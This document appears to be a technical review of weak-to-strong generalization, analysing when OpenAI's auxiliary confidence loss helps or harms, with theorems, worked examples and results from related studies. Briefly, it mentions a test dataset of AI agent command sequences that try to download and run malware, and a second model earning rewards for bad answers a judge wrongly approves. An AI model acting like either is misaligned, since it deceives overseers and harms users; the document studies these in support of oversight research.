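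The inequality doesn't support such a general conclusion. RCE contains the same entropy term, and $\text{RCE} - H(S)$ is $\text{KL}(S\,\|\,W)$, the misfit from the original theorem. Making the student more confident changes both RCE and $H(S)$, and may also change $\epsilon$. A student that becomes more confident in its wrong answers is worse, even though it could have greater misfit and lower entropy.

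Whether greater confidence improves a student's cross-entropy depends on its accuracy. Suppose a student raises its confidence in its chosen answers from 0.7 to 0.9. Its cross-entropy against the truth falls by 0.25 on each question it gets right and rises by 1.10 on each one it gets wrong, so the average falls only if the student is right more than about 81% of the time. Its accuracy doesn't change, because its answers are the same. Rewarding confidence can improve accuracy only by changing which answers the student learns.

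Xu and colleagues also tested the auxiliary loss on two datasets of preferences between responses, using six pairs of GPT-2 or Qwen models. On the helpfulness data, it gave higher accuracy than ordinary cross-entropy in all six pairs, by 0.6 points on average. The two largest gains, 1.7 and 1.3 points, came with Qwen-14B as the student. On the harmlessness data, it raised accuracy in only one pair, and accuracy fell by 0.1 points on average. Yao and colleagues had found a slight improvement on data from the same source, so their result doesn't look very robust.

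Their own method beat ordinary cross-entropy in all 12 comparisons, usually by a small amount. It uses reverse cross-entropy for the weak labels that the supervisor is least sure about and ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. Reverse cross-entropy suits uncertain labels because moving every label closer to 0.5 by the same proportion weakens its effect without changing which answer it favours. The method doesn't use the student's own answers, so its success isn't evidence that rewarding those answers helps.

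### Mixing two biased sources

The most direct theoretical criticism comes from Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*. They treat a pretrained model as a mixture of concepts, such as personas, and alignment as choosing one of them. The weak supervisor demonstrates the right concept but does it badly. In their running example, the supervisor is a small model that answers questions like a pirate and gets the facts wrong. The ideal student would copy the pirate's voice but answer from its own knowledge.

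In their mathematical model, each concept is a list of coefficients for a linear function, and different concepts are at right angles to each other. Training pulls the student towards the weak labels and, with strength $\eta$, towards the original pretrained model. With unlimited data, the result is a weighted average of the two. If $e_w$ and $e_p$ are the errors in the supervisor's and pretrained model's coefficients, the student's squared error is proportional to

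$$
\frac{\|e_w\|^2 + \eta^2\|e_p\|^2 + 2\eta\, e_w\!\cdot e_p}{(1+\eta)^2}
$$

Under the paper's assumptions, the last term in the numerator can't be negative, so the two errors can't cancel. If both sources are biased, the student's estimate is inconsistent, meaning that it doesn't converge to the right answer for any choice of $\eta$.

An inconsistent estimate can still be more accurate than the sources it combines. Suppose the squared errors of the supervisor and the pretrained model are 0.8 and 0.5, and the product $e_w\cdot e_p$ is 0.2, which the assumptions allow. An equal mixture has an error of 0.425, lower than either source alone, and the best possible mixture has an error of 0.4. Mixing therefore can't remove all the error, but it can still allow the student to surpass its supervisor.

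Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, extend the negative result to more general models. They also show that an idealised procedure could recover the right answer from the same kind of sources. They consider it impractical for real language models, but its existence means that the two sources sometimes contain the necessary information, even though simply mixing them doesn't extract it.

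Neither theorem is about the auxiliary loss. The model in the theorems predicts numbers, and the average of two slightly wrong numbers is usually still wrong. But on a yes-or-no question, an average of 0.6 counts as correct when the true answer is "yes". The 2024 paper notes that its model's outputs lack the clear separation between classes that theories of self-training often assume. The auxiliary loss also pulls the student towards its current answers, which the weak labels have already changed, instead of towards the original model.

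The same difference affects the experiment in the 2024 paper. The researchers wanted to test the auxiliary loss on GPT-4o mini, but OpenAI doesn't let outside users finetune it with a custom loss. As a stand-in, they included every training question twice, once with the weak supervisor's pirate answer and once with the strong model's own answer. They compared this with a chain of models, in which the supervisor trains GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then trains GPT-4o mini. In their own method, refinement, they prompt the strong model with some weakly labelled examples to write new answers, then finetune it on those answers.

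GPT-4o scored the results from 1 to 10 for content and pirate style. These are averages over four weak supervisors on 100 questions from each of two tests, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions:

| Method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for the auxiliary loss | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |
| Chain of models | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
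| Refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |

The stand-in preserved most of the strong model's accuracy but transferred much less of the style, as expected, since half of its training answers came from a model that had never learnt to talk like a pirate. The real loss would start with the weak labels alone, so the student might already have picked up the style by the time the confidence term's weight rose. We can therefore infer little from this experiment about how the real loss would perform.

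A loss that preserves the student's own answers may preserve its mistaken habits as well as its knowledge, and accuracy on yes-or-no questions can hide this. When the supervision is meant to change how the student behaves, the student's resistance to it could be the problem.

### Denoising and forgetting

*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) studies what happens when a model repeatedly learns from its own predictions. They first fit a linear model to noisy labels. In each later round, they draw new inputs, label them with the previous model and fit a new model to those labels. There are always more parameters than examples, so each fit can capture only part of the previous model.

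In the simplest case, the true signal lies along one direction in which the inputs vary especially strongly. The expected error after $t$ rounds is then the sum of a signal error $B_t$ and a noise error $V_t$. The signal error is

$$
B_t = r^2 s\left(1-\Big(\frac{s}{s+\tau}\Big)^{t+1}\right)^2
$$

where $r^2$ is the strength of the signal, $s$ is the variance of the inputs along its direction and $\tau$ is the ratio of parameters to examples, minus 1. This error grows with every round because each new fit loses a little of the signal. The noise error eventually vanishes, since each round divides what remains of it by $1+\tau$ and adds a smaller amount from the new random inputs.

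With $r^2 = 1$, $s = 25$, $\tau = 1$ and label noise of variance 1, the formulas give these total errors:

| Rounds of self-training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1.07 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 1.18 |

Two rounds of self-training work best, and by the fifth the model is worse than when it started. Early rounds remove noise faster than they lose signal, but later rounds have little noise left to remove.

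This procedure differs from the auxiliary loss in two ways. Each round discards the previous labels, while the auxiliary loss keeps the weak labels in every target. The procedure also leaves predictions unrounded, so it lacks the hardening that amplifies the model's leanings. The U-shaped curve therefore doesn't apply to the number of training steps with the auxiliary loss.

The noise disappears because each round of self-training keeps whatever lies along the strong direction and gradually removes the rest. The theorem assumes that the true signal lies along that direction. If the supervisor had a systematic bias along it, self-training would preserve the bias just as well. The theory of random noise may therefore be more encouraging than a real supervisor's mistakes justify.

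### Towards a theorem about the loss itself

Any theory of the auxiliary loss must explain why the student's own answers should be good enough to reinforce. Pretraining is the obvious reason. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse its role in a mathematical model where a student with random starting parameters can't learn the task even from correct labels. Pretraining places the student near the right parameters $v^*$. In that region, the gradient $g$ of the average loss on weak labels satisfies

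$$
g\cdot(v-v^*) \;\ge\; \mu\,\|v-v^*\|^2 - \phi\,\|v-v^*\|
$$

Here $v$ is the student's current parameters, $\mu$ measures how strongly the true task pulls the student towards the right parameters $v^*$, and $\phi$ limits how much the supervisor's bias can disturb that pull. The right-hand side is positive while the student is further than $\phi/\mu$ from $v^*$, so training on weak labels still moves it closer on average. The supervisor's bias can cancel the improvement once the student is nearer than that. This predicts an early gain followed by a plateau. The paper also tests hundreds of partly pretrained language models and finds that students begin to surpass their supervisors only after enough pretraining.

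*From Linear to Nonlinear* has a different model that would suit an analysis of the auxiliary loss. Its inputs contain easy signals, hard signals or both, along with noise. The weak supervisor can learn only the easy signals, so it correctly labels almost every input that contains one and guesses on the rest. The stronger student learns the hard signals from examples that contain both kinds, because the supervisor labels those correctly.

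In the paper's simulation, 30% of examples had both kinds of signal and another 30% had only a hard signal. The supervisor should therefore mislabel about 15% of all examples, and its measured accuracy was 85.1%. Among examples with a hard signal, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by about three to one. This ratio favors the student learning the hard signals correctly, and is similar to the expansion condition with $c = 3$.

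The paper proves that, with plenty of data, the student at some early point in training predicts the true answer for every training example, including those with wrong labels. At that point, its error on new examples is also close to zero. The paper suggests that accuracy later falls because the student has little left to learn from the correct labels, so the wrong ones dominate the gradient.

The auxiliary loss could slow this decline, as the earlier formula shows. Suppose the student gives the true answers a probability of 0.98. Under naive finetuning with hard labels, each correct label has a gradient of size 0.02 and each wrong one 0.98, so one wrong label offsets 49 correct ones. With a weight of 0.75 on the student's own answers, the wrong label's gradient falls to 0.23, enough to offset only 11 or 12 correct ones. If the student's probability dropped to 0.75, the wrong label's gradient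 would be zero.

This suggests that the loss's effect depends on when its weight passes 0.5. If that happens too early, the loss should lock in the student's initial guesses. If it happens after the student has learnt the hard signals but before it has learnt the supervisor's mistakes, the student should stay close to perfect. If it happens later still, the loss should reinforce the mistakes the student has copied. With very little data there may be no good time, because the student memorises the wrong labels before it learns the hard signals. Adding the loss to the paper's existing simulation and varying when it starts would easily test these predictions, and a proof for the same model would be the first direct theorem about the loss.

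## Conditions under which the loss fails or does harm

The auxiliary confidence loss can only preserve disagreement that already exists between the student and its supervisor. If the student has learnt to repeat the supervisor's mistakes by the time the loss places a high weight on the student's own answers, the loss increases its confidence in those mistakes.

### Errors that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues tested how much the kind of mistake supervisors make matters. They recorded a mid-sized model's activations on SciQ, a science question dataset, and trained linear probes on those activations. Each weak supervisor could use only the first part of the activation list, while the student could use all of it. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra activations. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and gave hard labels to another 13,000.

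With ordinary training, the students barely improved on these supervisors and agreed with them much more often than the supervisors were right. Burns and colleagues then randomly flipped some of the correct labels to match each supervisor's accuracy exactly. Students trained on these labels became far more accurate than the labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 activations. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so it had removed the random errors and kept the ones it could copy.

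They also tried other patterns of error on the language tasks, again flipping as many correct labels as a real weak supervisor would get wrong, but choosing which ones by a rule. One rule flipped the labels of the longest prompts, and another those of the shortest. Others picked the questions on which the strong ceiling was least confident, or those it got right with the most confidence. The results varied widely, even though the labels were equally accurate. Students learnt the longest-prompt errors much faster than they learnt a small model's errors, whereas with random errors their accuracy often rose throughout training.

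The auxiliary loss's warm-up makes fast copying a particular problem. If a student has already learnt to reverse its answers on long prompts when the weight passes 0.5, the loss will reinforce the reversals. This is an inference from the formula, but Burns and colleagues report that the loss can still help when errors are easy to imitate.

The most extreme test in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" made the weak labels trivial to imitate by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak label as the writer's opinion and asked what the model thought. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.002 with naive finetuning and 0.046 (±0.108) with the auxiliary loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. The loss brought a real improvement on several tasks, so it must have done little or nothing on most of the others.

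The auxiliary confidence loss can make the student more confident in a mistake than its supervisor was. Suppose the weak label gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.7, and the student has learnt to copy it. If the confidence term has a weight of 0.75, the student's target for that answer becomes 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 = 0.925.

A model trained on human writing may be able to predict a human supervisor's opinion without seeing it in the prompt. The finding that larger students copied fewer mistakes may therefore not carry over to human supervisors, since those students may just have been bad at imitating small models. The test with the label in the prompt probably exaggerates the danger, though, because no model can predict an individual person's judgements perfectly. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-graders supervise a strong model to show how easily the model copies real human errors.

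### Unbalanced classes

The median threshold assumes that half of the answers in a batch are correct. Suppose a batch of 100 has 90 correct answers, and the student ranks all of them above the 10 incorrect ones. The threshold still sets only the top 50 predictions to 1, so 40 correct answers get a hardened prediction of 0. If the weak label for one of them is 0.9 and the weight on the hardened prediction is 0.75, the target is 0.225, and training pushes the student to reject a correct answer even though the weak label was right. A student that matched the hardened predictions exactly would score 60% on this batch, compared with 90% for one that accepted every answer.

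Even with a perfect ranking, the share of hardened predictions that are wrong equals the gap between the true share of correct answers and one half. In OpenAI's main experiments, no class made up more than 55% of a dataset, so this share is at most 5%, apart from chance variation between batches. As described earlier, rewarding confidence did harm on strongly unbalanced data and when the balancing step was left out. Some balancing therefore seems necessary, even though splitting the data in the wrong proportion also does harm.

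Estimating the split from the weak supervisor's predictions, as Burns and colleagues recommend, works well if the supervisor's soft labels are accurate as probabilities, because their average then equals the true share of correct answers. Counting its yes-or-no answers is less reliable. If the supervisor is right about 70% of each class in the example, it labels 63 of the 90 correct answers and 3 of the 10 incorrect ones as correct. The threshold would then set the top 66 predictions to 1, and 24 correct answers would still get the wrong hardened prediction.

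Very rare cases are harder still. Suppose 1% of programs are malicious and each batch holds 32 programs. Nearly three quarters of batches would contain no malicious program. Even with a perfect estimate of the split, the expected number of malicious programs per batch would be 0.32, which rounds to zero. Hardening would then label every program safe, including the few that the student had correctly identified as malicious.

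In a February 2026 study of this kind of problem, Canavan and colleagues tested unsupervised methods, including CCS, and "easy-to-hard" methods, which learn from correct labels on an easier task. They did not test finetuning or any weak-to-strong method, so their results bear on the auxiliary loss only by analogy.

One dataset contained sequences of ten computer commands from an AI agent that was either doing its task honestly or trying to download and run malware. The training set was 50%, 99% or 100% safe, and the methods had to rank new sequences by how safe they were. With 99% or 100% safe examples, the only method to reach an AUROC above 0.75 was a probe trained on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger. It didn't train on the command sequences, so their balance couldn't affect it. The probe scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but only 0.67 on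 the 8-billion-parameter version, where CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data.

Their results on school mathematics problems are less consistent. As expected, CCS did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct than when the set was balanced. But when every solution was incorrect, it did about as well as with balanced data or better. Subtracting the means in CCS should have removed the difference between true and false in both cases, so the damage from imbalance can be hard to predict even when the mechanism seems clear.

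Canavan and colleagues suggest using a weak classifier to roughly label the training set, then resampling it to balance the classes. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor is already such a classifier. Resampling would also work better for rare cases than moving the threshold, provided the supervisor can find enough of them.

### Students that are confidently wrong

In OpenAI's experiments, the loss helped little or did some harm when the supervisor and student were close in size, and on tasks where larger models did worse even with correct labels. On those tasks, pretraining may have made the student's initial answers worse, for example by teaching it a popular misconception more thoroughly. The loss would then strengthen an error that the weak labels could have corrected.

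PGR can hide this harm. Suppose the supervisor scores 70%, the strong ceiling 66% and the student 64%. The student is worse than both, but its PGR is (64 − 70)/(66 − 70) = 1.5, which would normally mean that it outperformed the ceiling.

When a student is already right nearly all the time, the loss has few mistakes to correct and could spoil many correct answers. This may explain why Xu and colleagues found that it improved judgements of helpfulness but not of harmlessness. When Qwen-1.8B supervised Qwen-14B, for example, the naively finetuned student was right on 66% of the helpfulness comparisons and 96% of the harmlessness ones.

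The warm-up is meant to protect students that are wrong only at the start of training, but Xu and colleagues note that it needs careful tuning. Choosing the best warm-up requires correct answers to check the students' answers against, and weak-to-strong training is meant for tasks where those are not available.

The loss's weakness at small gaps could also limit its use in Burns and colleagues' plan. They hoped to align a moderately superhuman model and have it do further alignment research. As an example, they suggest that supervision might need to bridge a gap of at most four orders of magnitude in effective compute. By EleutherAI's rough rule, that corresponds to a student with about 100 times as many parameters as its supervisor, close to the gap between GPT-2 and Qwen-14B. Between those two models, the loss raised the average PGR by only two points. This comparison is crude, since people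 have no parameter count, but the loss worked best across a much wider gap than the plan involves.

### Written answers

A batch of written answers does not divide into two groups that can be balanced, so Burns and colleagues suggest the product loss described earlier as a possible substitute.

Cui and colleagues applied the auxiliary loss to each token and saw little benefit. One possible reason is that a model's most probable next token often reflects wording more than knowledge. Suppose the student is asked for the capital of Australia and assigns a probability of 0.40 to "Canberra" as the first word and 0.35 to "The". Both can begin a correct answer, so reinforcing "Canberra" makes the student's wording less varied but doesn't make its answers more accurate.

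A more serious problem arises when the supervisor's text contains a mistake. The student is usually trained to predict each token from the supervisor's earlier tokens. If the supervisor writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the loss can preserve the student's preference for "Canberra" at that point. But the student predicts the later tokens from text that already says "Sydney", so its own most probable tokens will tend to elaborate on the mistake, and the loss would then reinforce them. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens.

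The weak labels are also less reliable in this setting. To transfer probabilities between models with different tokenizers, Cui and colleagues assume that the supervisor and student have similar confidence in tokens at similar positions. This assumption is least likely to be true where the models disagree, which is where the loss is supposed to help.

Somerstep and colleagues' stand-in for the loss avoids both difficulties, though style suffers. It trains the student on the strong model's own complete answers, which don't continue the supervisor's text, so the supervisor's mistakes don't carry over in this way.

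Developers could also turn writing back into a yes-or-no task. They could use the auxiliary loss to train a model that judges answers, then reward a second model for writing answers that the judge approves. Burns and colleagues leave open whether the judge would stay reliable while the second model was trained to win its approval. The second model would earn rewards for any bad answer that the judge confidently accepted, and the auxiliary loss might have made the judge more confident in some of those answers.

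### When another concept is more salient than truth

Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the CCS objective. Canavan and colleagues measured how much this kind of problem matters in practice, using a wider range of methods and more realistic data. They took pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect, made a randomly chosen solution in each pair stand out, and gave the pairs to the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

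When the prompt mentioned a professor who supported one solution's answer, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when one solution instead had extra punctuation, and within 2 when it was in a different tense. The professor's opinion plays a similar role to the weak label in OpenAI's modified prompts. These methods' predictions followed it although no label had rewarded doing so.

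Stating the desired concept clearly did not solve the problem, either on the political statements described earlier or on a second dataset of comments from a news site. The prompt asked whether each comment was sexually explicit, but the predictions from all but one method matched toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely. The exception was bootstrapped prompting, in which the model repeatedly labels some examples and then sees them with those labels in its next prompt.

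The method most like the auxiliary loss also combined labels with a reward for confidence. It trained a probe on a weighted sum of the CCS objective and ordinary cross-entropy against the correct labels on the easy dataset. Canavan and colleagues also combined up to 256 probes into ensembles, hoping that some would track truth. These approaches sometimes helped, but none was reliable.

The auxiliary loss should cope better, because its weak labels are about the task itself. Suppose a supervisor is right about 70% of political statements, and political leaning is unrelated to truth. A student that sorted the statements by leaning would then agree with only about half of the labels, and early training would push it towards a better rule. This protection fails if the student's own answers dominate the target before the student has changed its rule. It also fails if the supervisor is politically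 biased, as a human supervisor may well be, because the labels then reward the student for sorting by politics.

### Questions without a correct answer

Some questions have no correct answer, or none that a model could know, and a good method should leave the model uncertain about them. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Each method gave every item a score for truth. To compare a method's confidence on the two kinds of item, they calculated

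$$
\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(X)}
$$

where $G$ is the scores on mathematics and $X$ is an equal mixture of the scores on both kinds of item. The result is 0.5 if both sets of scores have the same distribution, and approaches 1 if the political scores cluster tightly around the average mathematics score.

With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 0.6, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. For some methods, the low figure partly reflects a flaw in the dataset, because they had learnt to tell mathematics from politics. More worryingly, bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying every politically liberal answer as correct, according to Canavan and colleagues' own summary of the work. Bootstrapped prompting closely resembles the auxiliary loss, since both feed a model's answers back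 to it as labels.

The auxiliary loss can make the student overconfident on questions that have no correct answer. Suppose the supervisor gives such a question a probability of 0.5 and the student gives 0.55. Naive finetuning correctly pulls the student towards 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5 and a weight of 0.75, the auxiliary loss instead sets a target of 0.875, which pushes the student from a slight leaning to a confident claim.

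### Damage to calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives an 80% chance of being correct should be correct. People could use a well-calibrated student's probabilities to decide which answers to check.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a limit on how far a student's calibration can differ from its supervisor's. Let $E_S$ and $E_W$ be their calibration errors, meaning the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency. For yes-or-no questions, the theorem gives

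$$
|E_S - E_W| \;\le\; \sqrt{1-e^{-D}}
$$

where $D$ is the average KL divergence from the weak labels to the student's predictions. A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly has the same calibration error. The guarantee weakens quickly as the two diverge. At $D = 0.1$, the errors can already differ by 0.31, which is enough to make a student's probabilities useless for deciding what to check.

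In experiments on harmlessness judgements with GPT-2 and Pythia models, Yao and colleagues found that larger students tended to have larger calibration errors. When they trained students for longer on labels from the smallest models, calibration improved but accuracy fell, and both moved towards the supervisor's values. The accuracy of GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, fell below its supervisor's 90.95%. They did not use the confidence loss for any of these students. If imitating the supervisor improves calibration at the expense of accuracy, the confidence loss might improve accuracy but worsen calibration, because it discourages imitation.

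The auxiliary loss also affects confidence directly. The next table gives the probability that a student's prediction would converge to if the student and its supervisor favoured the same answer, based on the earlier analysis with a threshold of 0.5.

| Weak label | Naive finetuning | Weight of 0.5 | Weight of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.925 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.975 |

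Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were usually well calibrated. If 70% of the answers with a weak label of 0.7 are correct, and the student has no other information about them, the loss at a weight of 0.75 makes the student overconfident by 22.5 percentage points. At that weight, a fully trained student cannot represent moderate uncertainty, because its predicted probability never settles between 0.25 and 0.75, whatever the weak label. In practice, students' predictions will usually be less extreme.

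The loss can also improve calibration. In the earlier example, where the supervisor gets 20% of its labels wrong at random, a naively finetuned student that recognises every correct answer gives each of them a probability of only 0.8, although it is always right. With a weight of 0.75, that probability would rise to 0.95. This improvement depends on the student recognising the correct answers, so the loss should do the most damage on questions where the student knows little beyond what the labels tell it, which are also where people most need to be warned that it is unsure.

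Developers usually fix a model's calibration by rescaling its probabilities to match its accuracy on examples with known answers. Weak labels are a poor substitute for known answers because many of them are wrong. Suppose a student is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while its supervisor is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The student would agree with only 66% of the weak labels, so it would look badly overconfident even though it was perfectly calibrated.

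No one appears to have published calibration figures for students trained with the auxiliary loss. Researchers who have replicated the method could calculate them from saved predictions and the correct test-set answers, without training new models.
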